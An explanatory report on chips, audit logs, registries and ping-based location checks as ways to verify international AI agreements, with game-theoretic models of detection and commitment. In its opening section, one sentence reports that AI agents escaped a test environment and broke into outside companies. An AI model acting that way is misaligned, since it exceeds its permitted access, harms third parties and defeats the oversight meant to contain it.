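# Technical commitment devices for AI: chip controls, audit logs and provenance records as means of making agreements verifiable

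## Why AI agreements need checking, and what there is to check

Technical commitment devices for AI are arrangements of chips, software and records that let a company or government show that it is keeping a promise about its AI work, or that make the promise hard to break. In July 2026, more than a thousand people who build the most capable AI systems asked for tools of this kind. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), called on the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast the most advanced AI advances once AI systems do much of the research themselves. The count was 1,134 on the first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and above 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

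The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text as companies. The signatories requested tools rather than a pause, although some would go further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support them. They worried that AI that does AI research might raise capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control the results. A week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety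 slowdown* (2026).

According to the signatories, companies and countries do not simply slow down because each is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A laboratory that held back alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and the world might be no safer. Governments reason in the same way. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his reply to illustrate the "assurance dilemma", in which two adversaries can reach a deal that benefits both without either knowing whether the other will keep its word. Each party might hold back if it could see the others doing so, but at present it mostly cannot.

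Since July, discussion has shifted from tools towards limits. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, without halting training. He would make this commitment verifiable mainly through outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These steps do not limit what either country builds.

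On-site evaluators may be enough to check agreements between companies that answer to the same government. Between the United States and China, the same arrangement would let each side's inspectors near some of the other's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The reverse is also true up to a point, so better verification devices would reduce the access each country has to grant the other.

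The signatories were right that the tools are missing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Experts disagree much more about the hardware. Their estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

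### Verification, enforcement and transparency

Verification means establishing whether a party's claim about its AI activity is true, while enforcement means preventing or penalizing violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply, and when they appear not to, it mostly leaves enforcement to other states by referring the case to the UN Security Council.

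Some devices both prevent violations and provide evidence of compliance. For example, if a chip cannot run unapproved jobs, its owner can point to that restriction as evidence of compliance. This is convenient but somewhat dangerous, because whoever controls the restriction can use it for other purposes. Baker and colleagues suggest that any enforcement action through such a device should require approval from several parties.

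Transparency is weaker than either. A company that publishes the size of its training runs is being transparent, but its readers still have to take its word. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, from which a regulator learns what happened, from verification, which confirms that the monitoring report is true. Most existing regulation relies on transparency rather than verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the EU, the United States and China have all adopted measures under which developers report on their own systems, and that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

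Technical devices also cannot ensure that an agreement's rules are good. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes three components of an AI agreement: the rules, an institution that applies them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms. Even if a verifier proves that a developer trained a model with fewer operations than the agreed maximum, the model might still be dangerous.

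The literature borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party whose conduct is examined the prover and the party that examines it the verifier. A prover can be a company or a state, and a verifier can be a regulator, an international body or a rival. Under a treaty between two powers, each would be both prover and verifier. The prover wants to convince the verifier while revealing as little as possible, since its models, code and customer data are worth stealing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires that the prover be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the inspected traffic and that the verifier be unable to extract the prover's secrets from the inspection equipment.

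A prover can also refuse to cooperate. Nuclear inspectors treat refusal as a presumed violation, and Baker and colleagues carry this approach over to AI.

### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Analysts commonly express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, whatever chips it contains. A server is a computer, typically with eight AI chips. A cluster is a set of servers joined by a fast internal network so that they can work on one job. Separate connections, usually with much lower bandwidth, link the cluster to the outside world. Baker and colleagues call a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control, even if the chips are in different places.

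Clusters do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and training creates or changes a model by adjusting them. The chips run the model on examples, measure how wrong it was, calculate a small correction for every weight, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections for the whole set of weights, whereas a cluster that serves customers only needs to send out text. The distinction between training and inference is less clear than it used to be, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and the attempts themselves are inference.

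Compute is the processing power behind both kinds of work, or the chips that supply it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training, and real jobs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) therefore performs about

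10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This cluster would reach that limit in about a month, while a hundred of the same chips would need nearly eight years. The limit is a compute threshold, an amount above which an agreement forbids or regulates an activity. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that negotiators can set a threshold in FLOP, which limits the total computation in a job, or in FLOP/s, which limits how fast a facility can compute.

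The same arithmetic is the main reason why proposals for verification concentrate on chips. If a verifier knows how many chips a party has and how long they have been running, it can work out the most computing the party could have done with them. Model weights, training data and algorithms provide no such limit, because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. Chips are physical objects that draw power and give off heat, and each one can be in only one place. They also come from very few sources. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is a lot to track but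 still countable.

This approach has two weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a threshold that is adequate when negotiators sign may be too generous a few years later. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, because a chip training a forbidden model looks from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Somebody has to keep records of what the chips did, and the verifier needs a way to tell whether the prover has altered those records.

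### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a large unknown file from its hash, or to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. If the verifier later demands the file, only the original will match. A match shows that the file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are true, because a false record can be hashed too.

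A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. If a chip signs the message "chip 4711 loaded the model with hash 2cf24dba… at 09:00", anyone with the public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key. If someone changes 09:00 to 10:00, the check fails. Signatures are reliable only if the private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting it as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because a thief who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be anywhere. Signatures and hashes are often used together. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier uses signatures and hashes from the training process to detect tampering with a model or with the record of how it was made.

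### Four promises to test the devices against

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". "We will develop AI responsibly" is not one. These four are, or at least come close:

1. The training cap: no training run exceeds an agreed compute threshold.
2. The inference-only promise: these particular chips run finished models and train nothing.
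3. The tested-model promise: the model that a developer deploys is the one that passed the agreed tests.
4. The research cap: at most a stated share of a developer's compute goes to research that makes models more capable.

The training cap is one of the policy goals that Scher and Thiergart analyse in detail. It is hard to verify because the verifier must establish that no training run above the cap happened anywhere. A prover can account for every hour of every chip in its declared data centres and still break the cap at a site the verifier doesn't know about. It could also split one large run inside the declared data centres into pieces that each look harmless.

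The inference-only promise is easier to check because it is narrower. The verifier needs to watch only the chips named in the promise, and can look for the exchange of corrections that training usually requires. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot of such checks, lists the promise among its examples. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes it among the goals of a proposed monitoring system. The promise does not cover which model the chips are running, or for whom.

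A verifier can check much of the tested-model promise by comparing hashes. The testers record the hash of the weights they examined, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the weights in service. It is harder to show that the answers customers receive come from those weights, and that no second, untested model is running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues note that a check on the company's public website would not settle this, because the most important deployments may be internal, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test and route it to the approved model.

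The research cap comes closest to addressing what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared, but it is the hardest of the four to check. A training cap would miss nearly all of an automated researcher's work. The researcher is a finished model, so its own work is inference, and it may run thousands of small experiments that each stay far below any training threshold. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. A ceiling on research compute could be one such limit. But if the ceiling is a share of total compute, a prover can cheat by labelling research as customer service or safety work, or by inflating the total with pointless jobs on idle chips. The labels are the harder problem, because an experiment on how models learn to reason may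 serve safety, capability or both, and the chips perform the same operations in each case.

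## When a promise to hold back is credible

A rival's promise to hold back gives little assurance by itself, because a government that intended to cheat would promise the same. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that parties need a binding promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". His example is the right to be sued, a privilege of corporations that sounds like a burden. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not force it to repay.

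Advocates of technical commitment devices hope to give states and AI developers a similar way of binding themselves. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Both sides do better if both hold back than if both race.
2. Each side would do better still by cheating while the other holds back.
3. The other side can detect cheating in time to respond.
4. Detection leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

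If all four conditions are true, each side can expect the other to comply out of self-interest. The devices mainly help with detection. They cannot make restraint worth more than racing, or make a government respond to what it discovers.

### A worked example

Suppose two powers each choose whether to hold back or race, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
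| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma is an example of what *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) calls a commitment problem, in which states cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because at least one would have an incentive to renege.

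With a verifier in place, secret cheating is caught with probability p. If it is caught, the victim starts racing too and each side gets 1. A cheater's expected payoff is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4, or 4 − 3p. Honesty yields 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when p is at least 1/3. The threshold is this low because a cheater gains 1 if undetected but loses 2 if caught.

False alarms raise the minimum probability p of detecting cheating that is needed to make a promise credible. If a mistaken accusation ends an honest agreement with probability f, the expected payoff from honesty falls to 3 − 2f, and p must be at least (1 + 2f)/3. With a 10% false-alarm rate, p must be at least 0.4.

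Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar figure from a more detailed model of a pause between two countries. With payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for undetected cheating and 1 for a race, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan also notes that a country that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68% of the time. A government worried about a reckless or overconfident rival would want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

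Better detection reduces how much trust the parties need at the start, well beyond the point where it makes cheating unprofitable. Even with monitoring, neither side wants to be the only one holding back, so a race remains a stable outcome if both sides expect one. In the worked example, ignoring false alarms, a side should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is at least (1 − p)/2p, where p is the chance of detecting cheating. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the required confidence from 75% to 12.5%.

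### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the AI companies' position in July a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and some formal work supports that description. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone to improve safety loses ground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the case for racing but rejects that reasoning, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes the opponent more likely to race.

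*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, because winning a race to a system that nobody can control is worth little. In the worked example, treating the race as a trust dilemma would cut the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2, so a side would race only if it feared that the other would. Even without monitoring, holding back makes sense for a side that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply. With a 40% chance of detecting cheating (p = 0.4), that threshold falls to 30%. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

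If coordination were the only problem, though, talking should solve it, and Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in that case. Talking probably falls short because neither government knows how the other sees the danger. A leader who expects to control whatever his country builds faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who doesn't faces a trust dilemma, and the two may well be negotiating with each other.

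*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how states' incentives depend on how severe they consider a loss of control of AI, relative to the value of winning safely. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When states consider the loss severe enough, both pause whatever the other does. When they rate its severity low, both race, especially if they are closely matched, and the prisoner's dilemma falls in this range. In between, the two may face a trust dilemma, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Monitoring would be unnecessary in the first case and most useful in the others.

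Mutual restraint can also leave both sides worse off than a race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely get only 1. On these payoffs alone, they would have no reason to agree to restraint, so there would be nothing to verify. But over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Restraint is therefore better for both once the accumulated risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

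Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a firm that develops AI faster than that exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. They compare two simple strategies, racing and keeping pace with safety. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and racing no longer is when it is high. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to keep pace with safety, but only if they believe in the danger. Verification devices do nothing to change the view of a government or company that thinks the risk is small.

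### Why late detection counts as none

Repetition often keeps people honest, because someone who cheats loses future business. Schelling suggested creating this effect by dividing a large bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, each may wait for the other to pay first. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. States could apply the same idea to AI by agreeing to short, renewable limits.

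This works only if no single step is decisive. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter either of them, because the victim couldn't retaliate. If one undetected advance in AI could give a country a permanent lead, its rival would likewise be unable to retaliate. The p in the worked example is therefore the probability that a violation is detected while the victim can still respond.

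Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. AI Frontiers notes that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly and how they relate to training compute is poorly understood.

In Gan's model, the time available to detect cheating shrinks as a pause goes on. Two countries pause, with one six months behind the other. Evidence of a secret programme turns up at random, on average m times a month, and is useful only within a response window of w months, so the chance of detection in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. The window for catching the follower is 12 months at the start, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and would slow down as it caught up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. After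 a year of the pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. A verifier that needs ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Shorter windows require more intensive monitoring, which costs more. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Agreements are harder to sustain between similar rivals. From the first day, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not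 forecasts. The direction of these effects is more reliable, and it suggests that a pause should limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for companies that keep new models internal before releasing them. At some intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain restraint only if hidden progress comes to light within a certain time. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A promise that covers only released models would let the companies control the length of this delay.

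Detecting cheating quickly still achieves nothing if the victim would rather not respond. In the worked example it does respond, because a race is worth 1 to it and being left behind is worth 0. Gan also tries a version with the much higher risks of the scenario his model is based on, where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then prefer to stay paused, so the rival has no reason to fear detection. The threat to resume racing becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research. In a milder version, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible at once, but restraint is worth so little that the countries would almost immediately stop paying for adequate monitoring at its original price.

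Some problems, such as open withdrawal, would remain even if each side could see everything the other did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much leaving first improves a party's chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies on verification alone may do poorly by this measure, since the parties keep the chips they would need to resume the work they agreed to stop.

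In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining state may attack now, even though both agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown, and more accurate information would not remove that fear. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to the period before one country develops superintelligence. If an AI agreement allowed one side's chip stock to grow faster, good monitoring would only give the other side an accurate view of its own decline.

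### How random checks produce a detection probability

A verifier usually cannot see what it cares about, such as whether a rival is building something dangerous. Schelling pointed out that a bargain may then have to refer to something observable instead, and that the parties may have to treat specified samples as representative of the whole. A compute threshold is one such observable substitute, and random checks of declared work provide the samples.

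Suppose a developer has submitted records of all its computing, divided into equal slices, and has misreported a share s of them. If the verifier checks k slices at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>.

If 0.1% of the slices are misreported, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has about a 96% chance of catching the developer. The 40% chance required in the worked example takes 511 checks. These numbers hardly depend on how many records there are, and are about the same for a million slices as for a billion. Detecting misreporting of 0.1% is also a fairly strict standard. For the cluster of 10,000 H100s described earlier, 0.1% of ninety days' work is 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than 1/300 of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold.

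The formula holds only if the slices represent equal amounts of computing. Otherwise, a developer could hide a huge training run in one record among millions. The developer must also commit to its records, for example by handing over their hashes, before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the formula must use s/2 instead of s, and the verifier needs about twice as many checks. Checking records also cannot reveal work on chips that the developer never declared.

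More checks also mean more false alarms. Two honest runs of the same AI computation can differ slightly, so a check may wrongly flag an accurate record. If one in 10,000 checks does so, an honest developer has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,200 checks. If each alarm ended the agreement, honesty in the worked example would be worth about 2.5 instead of 3. A sensible verifier would investigate a mismatch before calling it a violation, as long as the investigation fits within the response window.

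### Monitoring that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom open their facilities to inspection, even though detecting violations is valuable. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No deal is possible when the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow.

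The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose inspections raise p to 0.4 but also expose the inspected side's best algorithms. If those algorithms would raise the inspector's payoff in a race from 1 to more than 3, the inspector itself will break the agreement. The other side can foresee this and will refuse the inspections, even if it has no violation to hide.

Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war fits this description. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's cooperation.

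The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst when the restricted activity looks like permitted activity and takes place near other secrets. AI has both problems because forbidden training looks like ordinary work and runs in data centres that also hold model weights and customers' data. The exception is counting large data centres, which can be done from outside, much like counting warships.

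Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible and would never require perfect monitoring. This is the best argument for technical devices over ordinary inspections. A device that compares a sample of records with the work done, and reports only whether they match, could raise p while exposing very little. However, both sides would have to trust the device, so part of the problem would shift to how it is designed and made.

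### Commitments that carry themselves out

After verification, people still have to decide how to respond, and they may hesitate. A self-executing commitment removes that decision. Schelling gives the example of trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver is pointless. The best-known digital version is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) that can hold money and pay it out when a stated condition is met.

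Suppose each side in the worked example deposits a bond worth 2 and forfeits it if the verifier reports cheating. With no false alarms, the detection probability needed to keep each side honest falls from 1/3 to 1/5. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it falls from 0.4 to 0.28, a smaller improvement because honest parties sometimes lose their bonds too.

Sun, Crapis and colleagues report in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptographic commitments of this type already coordinate software agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake. They also describe weaknesses in existing mechanisms, including limited privacy and manipulation by users or intermediaries. A more basic limitation for AI agreements is that a smart contract can transfer a bond automatically but cannot observe what happens inside a data centre. Somebody has to supply that information, so the contract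 makes the penalty easier to enforce but violations no easier to detect. Losing the bond may also be a weak deterrent for a state that expects a decisive military advantage.

The easier an automatic penalty is to cancel, the weaker the commitment. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can undo this commitment by paying the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. A smart contract that nobody can amend prevents this, but it also leaves no way to correct a false alarm. Chips that block forbidden work have the same problem with more at stake, since a mistake could shut down a data centre.

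## Registering AI chips and verifying where they are

Random checks of a developer's records can expose false entries only for chips that the developer has listed. A verifier therefore needs its own list, called a chip registry, that starts at the factory. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described what a registry might contain: a serial number or other unique identifier for each chip, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it runs. Mobile networks already keep something similar. Every phone has a unique number, and a network refuses to connect a phone whose number is on its list of stolen phones.

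Each chip's identity should be stored inside it, normally as a private signing key that the chip can use but its owner cannot read, because a printed serial number would be too easy to swap. The manufacturer would record the matching public key when it makes the chip, and each owner would report sales and moves until the chip is destroyed.

Chip disposal needs as much checking as manufacture. If a country with a million AI chips reported that 5% of them fail each year, and nobody inspected the remains, it could write off 50,000 working chips in a year and run them somewhere else. That is five times as many chips as the cluster in the earlier example used to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month. To prevent this, owners would have to hand over their dead chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

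A registry is feasible because so few companies can make these chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Almost all of them also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor), and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The most advanced factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

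With several bottlenecks, a verifier can check one company's figures against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers shipped 600,000 stacks for that production run, the verifier should ask what happened to the other 100,000, which are enough for 20,000 more chips. Some will have been kept as spares or lost in assembly, so the two counts will never match exactly, but a large gap would be hard to explain.

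This works only for chips that come through those companies. Huawei's AI chips come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and a registry based on TSMC's output would miss them unless China allowed the same counting at its own factories. A new registry would also have to find the owners of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in use, and none of the measures described below would detect chips that escaped registration.

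### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A registry records where a chip should be. The leading method for checking that it is still there measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. The verifier sets up a landmark server, a computer in a known place that the verifier trusts.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
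3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature against the public key in the registry, and converts the round-trip time into a distance.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip produced it. The distance limit follows from the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so a chip that answers in *t* milliseconds can be at most 150*t* km away. A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km if the message travelled through ordinary fibre the whole way. A government could send signals faster over microwave or satellite laser links, so a verifier that suspects a government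 should use 1,500 km.

The chip's owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so the response time gives an upper bound on the chip's distance. Congestion, roundabout cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign also add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the bound. A chip 200 km away may well take 10 ms to answer, which gives a bound of 1,500 km. The verifier can tighten the bound by sending many pings and keeping the fastest. It can also use several landmarks, since the chip must lie within the distance bound for each one.

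A smuggler who moves a chip from Singapore to China might leave a relay in Singapore to answer the pings. This fails because the relay has to forward each challenge to China and wait for the chip's signature, which delays the reply. The trick works only if the smuggler can extract the signing key and put it in the relay.

The test is more useful the farther a chip is from the country being ruled out. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 12 ms cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city in less than 0.9 ms to rule out China, which leaves very little time for signing and network delays.

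A fast response can show that a chip is in a permitted location. A slow response is ambiguous, because the chip may be in China or behind a bad router. IAPS treats slow responses as leads, along with chips that stop reporting and sudden changes in a chip's usual response time. Someone still has to investigate these leads, since a new cable route can also change the response time.

Verifiers can try to locate a chip more precisely by comparing its response time with typical internet delays instead of the speed-of-light limit, but this makes the method easier to fool. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, meaning private cable without the usual congestion and detours, and a distant chip would then respond as quickly as a nearby one normally does. The speed-of-light limit does not have this weakness, but it is often too loose to be informative.

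GPS is far more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions, but it is a poor choice here because the chip's owner can feed the receiver fake satellite signals. The equipment to do this can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS. GPS signals are also unreliable indoors, where data centres keep their chips. Locating chips by nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi has similar security problems and would typically require an added antenna.

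### What tracking would cost and what it would miss

Brass and Aarne thought in 2024 that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system they considered would only have to show that chips are not in restricted countries, and they left open where the landmarks should go.

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more detailed assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. They judged pings more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. Pings are also cheaper than physical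 inspections and scale better.

CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces. One body would know where each chip should be and would keep checking its location, even after several resales. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Without a central body, the duty to report a chip's location might pass to whoever bought it, including a smuggler. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. CSET would first let companies try different methods, however, and leave BIS to decide later whether to require one.

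Inspectors would not have to check very many chips. If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 picked at random from the registry has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

The assessment expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but argues that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays two of them. Accuracy is about 20 miles at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and a location does not show who is using the chip. Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre, so even that accuracy requires nearby landmarks and very little unexplained delay. The article also reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip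 appear to be in a permitted location.

An imperfect system may still be worth having for export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. BIS has few investigators to trace such shipments through many countries, but they could at least start with a list of chips that have stopped responding. Verifying a treaty is harder, because a government that wanted to cheat could spend far more than a smuggler on deceiving the system.

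### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a tracking requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

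The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would not necessarily require location pings. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), pings are one of about four options, periodic on-site audits are another, and the Commerce Department would choose. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman's main complaint is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day, so the odds of detection in the 300-chip example would no longer hold.

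The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an MIT Technology Review interview from November. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm what Foster said.

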